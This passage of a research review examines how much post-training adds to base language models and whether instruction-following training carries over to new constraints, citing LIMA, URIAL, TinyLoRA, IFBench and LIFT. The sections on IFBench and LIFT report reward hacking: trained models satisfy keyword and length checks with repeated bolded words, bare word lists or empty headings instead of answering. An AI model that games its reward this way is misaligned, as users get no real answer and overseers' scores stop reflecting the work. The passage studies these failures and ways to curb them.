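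*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge identical responses to requests with several constraints. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

A weaker judge can also distort the ranking. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B score 36,227 answers to questions about language and literature. The two judges gave the same score 66.5% of the time. One question was about a joke in which a man, asked where he got a phone number, answers as if "number" meant his bright shirt. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, invented an explanation about a vinyl record. Sol gave this answer no credit, but Qwen gave it full marks. Overall, Qwen ranked GPT-OSS second of 17 models, while Sol and the human assessors both ranked it eleventh.

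### A fair trial for the base model

One of the largest recent gaps between base and post-trained models comes from the same benchmark. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote its 236 questions, and human assessors compared each response with an expert's ideal answer. Ministral 3 14B scored 2.5% of the available marks as a base model and 34.9% after instruction tuning. DeepSeek V3 rose from 2.7% to 40.5%.

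Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic competencies "piecemeal". Their procedure doesn't support that conclusion well. They gave each model one question at a time, with no worked examples or further explanation. A base model may respond to a bare question by writing more exam questions instead of an answer, as GPT-3 did when asked about the moon landing. The base models also had shorter output limits, and the assessors could see which model had written each answer. Both base models scored only 2.9% even on questions that every model had answered, so blank responses were not the main problem.

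A near-zero score can greatly understate what a model can do. Wang and Heckel cite a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters that scored 0.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 50.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. After Wang and Heckel adapted both models, the base model scored 40.5% and the trained version 46.3%. The first two figures come from earlier work with different settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the base model clearly had far more ability than 0.6% suggests. The LALA results are currently strong evidence that post-training makes these models more useful for such questions, but only weak evidence that it taught them linguistics, because the gap might also shrink in a fairer test.

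A fairer trial would put several example questions with ideal answers before each test question, allow both models equally long answers, and cut off the base model's output where it starts writing a new question. The researchers should choose the prompt using separate practice questions, because trying fifty prompts on the test itself and reporting the best result would overstate what the base model can do.

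### A worked example with four scores

Suppose researchers test a model on 100 questions and get these invented scores.

| Model and conditions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, bare prompt | 8 |
| Base model, five worked examples in the prompt | 41 |
| Base model, after brief tuning for the task | 58 |
| Post-trained model, bare prompt | 64 |

After post-training, someone who types in only a question gets 56 more correct answers. That figure is suitable for judging convenience, but not for judging what the model has learned.

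Worked examples alone add 33 correct answers without changing the model's parameters. If the examples only showed what an answer looks like, and did not supply a method the base model lacked, then the model could already answer these questions under the right conditions, and this part of the gain is elicitation.

Brief tuning adds another 17. If researchers tuned the model on a single labelled example and its own most common answers, as Wang and Heckel did, the ability behind such a gain probably came from the base model. If they used thousands of expert solutions, the model may have learned something new from them.

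The post-trained model still gets 6 more answers right than the tuned base model. These are the best candidates for a new capability, but with 100 questions the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the two scores are independent, so the lead could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the lead would be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers should also give the post-trained model the same brief tuning. If its score rose to 75, its lead over the tuned base model would be 17 points instead of 6.

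Now suppose the researchers try both models on a held-out type of task, and each answers 15 of 100 questions correctly. Equal scores would not show that post-training taught only the format of the original test. The post-trained model may have learned a real method that doesn't help with the new task, just as learning long division doesn't help anyone to spell. The new task may also require an extra skill that neither model has, or its format may confuse both. The researchers could check the last possibility by giving both models the same worked examples of the new task. If the post-trained model then scored higher, its training had carried over in a way that did not show up without the examples. If it still scored no higher, the models might differ on some other, untested task.

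## How small a change turns a base model into an assistant?

Researchers have looked for the smallest change that turns a base model into a usable assistant. They have cut the training set to a thousand examples, replaced training with a prompt, left the questions out of the training data, and trained as few as thirteen parameters. If such small changes are enough, the base model probably had most of the assistant's abilities already.

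In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for training a model to act as an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, they argued, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

### A thousand examples

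To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They picked 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful style. Crowd workers compared the new model, LIMA, with five other assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

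The figure for GPT-4 counts ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 still won 57% of the time. More importantly, the study never compared LIMA with the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't measure what the thousand examples added. Most of the rivals also had different base models. The Alpaca comparison avoids that problem and is good evidence that a few careful examples can beat many mediocre ones, but it doesn't show that 52,000 careful examples would do no better than a thousand.

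The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 16 responses did. The samples are small, but they suggest the model learned something more general than the thousand answers it was trained on.

### Replacing training with a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, choosing the most probable token each time. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that changed most were stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and parts of refusals and warnings. In an answer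 about the Chihuahua, the base model's top choice already matched the chat model's for the breed's name and most of the facts about its size.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. At every position, the base model is given the chat model's preceding words, so it never has to produce an answer on its own. If agreement at each token were independent, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens of a response only $0.777^{20}$, or about 0.6%, of the time. The disagreements actually cluster near the beginning, where a few words can decide whether the rest is an answer or another question. The comparison better supports a narrower claim, that the base model can supply the facts once it is given the opening of the response.

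Lin and colleagues then tried using a prompt called URIAL to supply the opening. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful assistant, gives three sample questions with answers, and stays the same for every request. The sample answers restate the question, list several points and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 instructions on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and engagement, using a scale of 1 to 5.

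| Base model | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the two stronger base models scored higher than their developers' post-trained versions. Part of the difference is probably due to style, since a judge that scores organised, friendly answers higher will give higher scores to a model prompted to write them. Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18 when the examples in its prompt were written plainly. Lin and colleagues say that post-training may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agent tasks.

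The result also depends on which models Lin and colleagues chose. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) ran the URIAL prompt on more base models and scored them on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted models were competitive, but only Llama-2 70B and the original Mistral 7B, both from Lin and colleagues' study, matched their official tuned versions. On the second turn, the prompted models did significantly worse than tuned ones, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. LIMA had a similar weakness, and Zhou and colleagues greatly improved its dialogue by adding just 30 conversations to the training set.

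### Answers without questions

A prompt like URIAL still shows the model that an answer should follow a question. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed that cue by deleting the instructions from LIMA's data and tuning two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on the responses alone. In other runs, they tuned the models on a single narrow task. A language-model judge then compared each tuned model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

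| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2 | Win rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Base models fine-tuned only on poems wrote recipes and biographies when asked. The OLMo column matters because OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining, so its base model is less likely to have been an assistant already. Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the training responses revealed the instructions by restating them. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin with a restatement, and removing the restatements barely changed OLMo's win rate.

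Even three handwritten rules made an unmodified Llama-2 follow instructions. The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With them, the model had a win rate of 24.4%.

The likely explanation is that a base model already connects requests with suitable answers but gives other continuations even more probability. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of the right response to an instruction with the probability of a good response to a different instruction. The base Llama-2 gave the right response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4%. The test is easy, because a request for tiramisu shares more words with a tiramisu recipe than with a sonnet. Together with the win rates, though, the result is strong evidence that pretraining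 teaches the link between request and answer. The chess result shows that the change made to the base model must still be of roughly the right kind, and a win rate of 24% leaves much for proper instruction tuning to improve.

### Training thirteen numbers

The size of a change to a model's weights can be measured more directly than the amount of data behind it. The standard way to keep the change small is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

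$$W' = W + AB$$

A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row, LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers. But a model has hundreds of such matrices, so even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trains about 3 million numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

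$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change to $W$, while $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main components of $W$. Each $P_i$ is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Every matrix in the model can share these numbers, so changing one of them can shift the whole network in a preset direction.

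Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on the GSM8K math word problems, and training 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a demonstration makes the model learn every word of a solution, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, all of it about the task.

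The size of the gain on GSM8K depends on the model's score before training, which the paper gives as 76% in one comparison and as 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, in another. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points. The gain was clearer on harder problems. The average across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters, which raised the average to 55.2%.

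Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment didn't start from a base model. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified TinyLoRA to base models from four families. Reinforcement learning with four or fewer parameters changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.9 points with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA of 81 million. Kulkarni and colleagues also searched for good parameter values by trial, without computing gradients. This search did better than reinforcement learning on Qwen but hardly differed from it on the other three models, which suggests that adjusting four parameters can do little to improve them.

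Training a few bytes of parameters therefore improves Qwen a lot, but this doesn't hold for models in general. Morris and colleagues mention one possible reason, that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights, and that the few trained parameters mostly change style, for example by making the model write longer solutions.

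### Where small changes fall short

The hypothesis makes one claim about where abilities come from and another about how little data is needed to bring them out. Some of the criticism applies only to the second claim.

Lin and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and colleagues (2023) on training open models to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation did not always give good results, and factual content depended on a strong base model. A model trained this way can sound like ChatGPT without having its knowledge, so style is a poor basis for judging a model. The result fits quite well with the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining.

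*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) showed that style can badly mislead a judge. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the other solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the same answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. LIMA, URIAL and the response-tuning experiments all rely on preference judgments, so they are good evidence about everyday requests but not about mathematics. On questions that need two facts, however, GPT-4o usually preferred the more accurate model.

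Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned models on up to 10,000 examples per task, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-step questions. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The curve has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't pass 100%, but it had not done so after a few hundred examples. When GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, formatting errors had levelled off by about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The mathematics trend also held on GSM1k, the newly written copy of GSM8K, so leaked questions don't explain it.

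This refutes the idea that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that later examples teach new reasoning, because the researchers did not test how often the base model could solve the same problems when given many attempts. They allow that training may help a model apply reasoning it already has, and using a known method more consistently would also reduce errors.

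Their experiment with news challenges the hypothesis more directly. They collected 100 events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended and tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, which combine the event with one further fact, rose from 12% to 37%. The model couldn't have learned those events in pretraining, so post-training can add knowledge when its data contain new facts. But the original hypothesis says only that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which is consistent with adding a hundred facts later.

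### What the output layer can't do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, located the change inside the network. In a language model, a stack of layers relates the tokens of a text to one another and produces a list of numbers, $h$. A final matrix, $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for each possible next token, $l = Wh$. Chen and colleagues froze the stack in the base Llama-2 and trained only the final matrix to match the chat model's predictions as closely as possible. They call what this transfers "superficial knowledge" because it can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the text.

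| Test | Llama-2 7B base | Base with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 66% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, the output layer alone reproduced all of the effect of safety training that these tests measured, nearly all of the gain in truthful answers, and about half of the gain in mathematics. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it reproduced about 60% of the gain in mathematics and two-thirds of the gain in truthful answers.

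In one example, a customer buys pastries for \$204, \$160 and \$330. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked through the purchase in the same steps as the chat model and got all three amounts right, but gave their sum as \$894, where the chat model correctly gave \$694. Working in steps was a matter of style that the new output layer could produce, but adding the numbers correctly depended on the frozen layers. A single problem can't establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with another of their measurements. With the retrained output layer, the base model's predictions nearly matched the chat model's over the first ten or so tokens and matched less well after that.

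These results show that chat training changed more than word choice, but the deeper changes weren't necessarily new abilities. Training could instead have made an existing addition procedure more reliable.

### Elicitation that isn't superficial

Some researchers accept that post-training draws on what the base model has but object to the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine. Teams start the year with these and gain a lot of speed from aerodynamics and other adjustments. Lambert's group raised the open model OLMoE's average on its post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

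Lambert thinks the LIMA study made a real observation but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner and improve its results on chat rankings, but reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a wide range of tests. Lambert calls this a change in behaviour, of which style is only the visible part. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can also improve a model more than training on millions of worked solutions, which Lambert takes as the best sign that the model already had the behaviours in some form.

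The analogy doesn't settle where the speed comes from, because a new wing is a new part. The OLMoE figures don't settle the question either. They show how much post-training can achieve, but they would look the same whether it had drawn out old skills or taught new ones. Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption is a sensible default for someone planning a training run, but it is weak evidence because few outsiders can search a model's pretraining data to check it.

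### Measuring the change in bits

A thousand examples, a 1,011-token prompt and thirteen parameters are all "small", but in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on a single scale. They define a task $T$ as a range of inputs with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches it using the model:

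$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

$P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. A program that solves word problems without a model would need to contain a working knowledge of English and arithmetic, and would presumably be very long, but one that can call a pretrained model may need only a good prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can call a pretrained model.

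To find short programs, the researchers built three kinds. The first contains a prompt, the second contains training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and the third contains the weights of a LoRA-style adapter. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so predictable text takes up fewer bits. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024. Standard software libraries count as part of the computer rather than the program.

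The untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text, and more than half of it is the script that runs the model. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

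#### The replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that scores should stop rising after a little training, as did Lambert. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by making the score part of the definition, since doing a task very well can require a much longer program than doing it fairly well. Olmo3-32B needed a program of 4,358 bits to reach 72.2% on GSM8K and one of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, to reach 78.4%. Even their largest programs improved little on that score.

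They reply to Chen and colleagues that a change confined to the output layer is not a very compact one. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, other programs were both shorter and more accurate, and they see no reason why superficial knowledge has to be in the last layer. They make a related point about studies that compress a fine-tuned model's weight changes to one bit per parameter. The compressed changes to a 3-billion-parameter model still take up 3 billion bits, while the GSM8K training data take up only about 30 million.

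These replies succeed partly by making the hypothesis more modest. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about where capabilities come from, whereas the new version is about how much a program has to add to use them. It doesn't define how short the program must be or what score counts as high. Someone who believes that ten thousand examples teach a model to reason better can accept all of these measurements.

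#### Before and after post-training

The same method can compare a model at different stages. The best score the researchers could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with randomly set weights and 67.6% after pretraining, which is strong evidence that most of the capability comes from pretraining. But reaching the best score could take a very long program. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, GSM8K scores stopped rising only when the program reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the model itself.

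After post-training, SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its best score on IFEval's checkable instructions rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits then made almost no difference to the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance accessible, and that post-training lets a shorter program reach it.

The 24-point rise doesn't fully fit the view that post-training only makes existing abilities easier to access, because the researchers could not reach 82.8% from the pretrained model with a program of any length they tried. One possible reason they give is that the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. If that is the reason, the program is short partly because the developers had already put its contents into the weights. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison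 on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained checkpoint also seems to date from before mid-training, which added another 3.2 trillion tokens, so post-training may not account for the whole rise.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can compute $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. Finding a program of 4,358 bits proves that the true complexity is no greater than that, but a better prompt that no one has thought of might give a shorter program. The measurements can therefore show that a model is easy to adapt, but never that it is hard to adapt. The search may also have missed short programs for the pretrained SmolLM3, in which case post-training shortened the program less than it appears.

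### Why a small change can still matter

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program but not the work needed to find it. A 40-digit safe code is only about 133 bits long, yet a thief has almost no chance of guessing it. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes can take about $4 \times 10^{62}$ different values. To find good ones, Morris and colleagues had the model answer 7,500 problems four times each in each of three rounds, and checked all of the roughly 90,000 answers. Accessible support depends on a budget for search as well as sampling, so a behaviour can have a very short program and still be out of practical reach for anyone without the means to find it.

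The effect of a small change can also grow as a response gets longer, because the model builds on its own earlier words. In the pastry problem, the base model wrote a heading and went straight to a wrong sum. The new output layer made it begin "To find the total cost", which led it to work out each amount step by step. A good prompt might have done the same, so this is probably elicitation, but the user still gets a better method of solving the problem, not just a politer answer.

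Studies of the weights have a similar limit. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes small, relatively sparse updates to a model, which is consistent with the idea that it adjusts existing mechanisms. But a sparse update could also supply the one missing step in an otherwise complete procedure, letting the model do something it couldn't do before, even though almost all of the procedure came from pretraining.

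## Does instruction training carry over to new kinds of instruction?

Models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned only on poems also wrote recipes when asked, so the habit of answering a request carries over easily. But users also attach conditions to their requests, such as a word limit or a phrase to avoid. If training teaches a model to work out what any condition requires and keep to it, the model should get better at conditions it has never practised. But training might instead teach particular conditions one by one, and then a model could do very well on a familiar benchmark and still fail users who set unusual conditions.

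### Why high IFEval scores stopped meaning much

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. A prompt might ask for a blog post of at least 400 words without commas. Programs check the responses, so scoring takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The strict score uses the response as written, while the loose score first removes opening and closing lines and some formatting marks, in case a remark such as "Here is your post" broke a rule.

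The checking programs also make IFEval easy to train for. A developer can add instructions of the 25 types to any request and use the programs to select the responses that follow them, which gives almost unlimited training data. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B report, which describes generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraints. By 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%.

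### Fifty-eight unfamiliar constraints

To find out how much of models' success on IFEval came from preparation for that test, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires a set number of different people's names. They attached the constraints to real users' requests from an unreleased part of a chat dataset, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. On the 300 prompts, leading models that did well on IFEval, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

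Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on their new constraints doesn't establish this alone, because they also set out to include challenging ones. For example, keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than reaching a minimum length, even without practice at either.

The training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The training constraints combined IFEval's 25 types with 29 new ones, called IFTrain, that don't appear in IFBench. Checking programs supplied the reward.

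| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types in the training data) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Training removed 59% of the failures on familiar constraint types and 26% of those on new ones, so it does carry over, but much less than the IFEval score suggests. The new types also share skills with the training data. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to exercise skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt, and IFBench draws on the same skills. On the scale of novelty described earlier, the new types are a new kind of exercise within a familiar domain.

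In further experiments, the researchers added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types to the IFTrain set. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number added. Training on a constraint therefore mostly helped with that constraint. The researchers also trained a model on one range of values and tested it on another, for example training with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing with limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the tested range, so part of what it had learned was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better.

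The IFEval score fell most when training left out the whole category of length or keyword constraints, and hardly changed when it left out upper and lower case or formatting. The model had less to learn about case and formatting, since before any of this training it already satisfied 94.2% of the formatting constraints and 82.9% of the case constraints, compared with 68.6% of those on length. The small effect of leaving them out therefore may not reflect transfer from the other categories.

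The choice of training method also mattered mainly for familiar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same prompts with reinforcement learning and with DPO. Reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), a difference that could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts.

Instruction tuning was unnecessary as a starting point. The researchers ran the same kind of training on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, using a template that made it reason before answering. The trained Llama model scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu model built on the same base, and base versions of Qwen and OLMo also beat their tuned counterparts. Longer reasoning may account for the difference, because the base models could write up to 10,240 tokens, five times the Tülu model's limit. Learning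 to follow constraints did not make the base models good assistants. The Qwen base model scored 53.7 on IFBench after training, but only 15.3% on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

### Satisfying the constraint and abandoning the task

The 12-point fall in the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score has a similar cause. A program that counts keywords can't check whether the response answers the question. In one example, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires an answer of at least 972 words that includes certain keywords and highlights some passages. The trained model responded with the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, over and over. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

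The damage extended beyond a few absurd outputs. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each response answered what was left. On average, responses from before the training scored higher than those from after it.

They tried to fix this by adding a reward model:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

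Here $V$ is the reward for satisfying constraints, $S$ is the reward model's score, and $F$ is the final reward. A response that satisfies the constraints now gets a bonus if the reward model scores it highly and a penalty if it doesn't. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to about 30, so the gain on new constraints shrank from 19 points to between 4 and 5.

If the model had only become better at counting and arranging words, rewarding good answers as well should have reduced the original gain only slightly. The large reduction suggests that much of the gain came from putting the constraint ahead of the request. For example, it is far easier to avoid repeating any word in a three-word answer than in a tiramisu recipe. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two models may have had different amounts of training. The researchers scored the second after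 1,100 steps, while their runs typically lasted about 2,000.

#### A broader reward

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, rewarded a wider range of constraints from the beginning. Their 22,000 training prompts averaged 6.2 constraints each, covering length, keywords and format, which programs checked, and content and style, which a reasoning model judged. They trained the version of Tülu 3 that had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

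| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| Third turn of a multilingual conversation | 40.3 | 54.0 |
| Standing instructions from a developer | 33.2 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 7.9 | 22.0 |

All the training prompts were single-turn and in English, so the second and third rows show transfer to new settings. Within IFEval, scores also rose for most constraint types outside the five the model had practised. When Peng and colleagues dropped the judge and rewarded only what programs could check, the score on CFBench, a Chinese test with many kinds of constraint, fell from 63 before training to 59. With both the judge and the programs, it rose to 72.

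This is fairly strong evidence that a broader reward carries over better. The rise on AlpacaEval is harder to compare with the fall Pyatkin and colleagues saw, because this model started much lower and had more room to improve. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on the same test.

Peng and colleagues also sampled from both models before the reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the models satisfied over 20 percentage points more of the prompts than with one attempt. Some short answers will satisfy a simple constraint by luck, but much of the later gain on IFEval was elicitation by the criterion of accessible support.

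#### Putting the task inside the reward

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) went further by turning the request itself into constraints. In its tasks, a model drafts a document from an outline. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the ice hockey world championships began. A language-model judge checks the last requirement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on their own training set, LIFT-Train.

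| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the outside tests here. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with expert-written criteria, many of them about tone, audience or content. IFTrain raised the score on IFBench by 16 points but lowered the score on AdvancedIF by 1.8. LIFT-Train raised the score on its own benchmark by 39.9 points and the scores on the two outside tests by less than one point each.

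Each training set improved performance on the constraints its own reward checked and did little elsewhere. Even on IFBench, LIFT-Train didn't help much. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that LIFT-Train raised the outside scores and IFTrain lowered them, but neither change is clearly different from zero, because with about 1,600 prompts each AdvancedIF score has a standard error of roughly one point.

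Some of the 39.9 points may also reflect the judge's biases, because the same judge supplied both the training reward and the test score. Human annotators reviewed 305 of its decisions, and it had accepted 45 of the 78 responses that they thought had failed.

The evidence that content requirements limit reward hacking is stronger. During training on IFTrain, the median length of responses to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By step 390, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 of the maximum reward. Some only listed the required words, and others were section headings with no text under them. Under LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words reached 0.8 of the maximum reward.

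Longer tasks produce longer responses, so the researchers also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, in the same prompt style as IFTrain. Responses did not collapse with this version either. The two datasets still differed in topic, but this result makes the content requirements the most likely explanation.

They work by making empty responses score lower than responses with real content. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with perfect formatting and no real content would earn almost nothing, but their scoring formula averages format and content constraints together, so a task with equal numbers of each would still give such a response about half marks. Even so, reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, and one that also covers the content scores higher, so training pushes the model towards writing the document.

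### Several constraints at once

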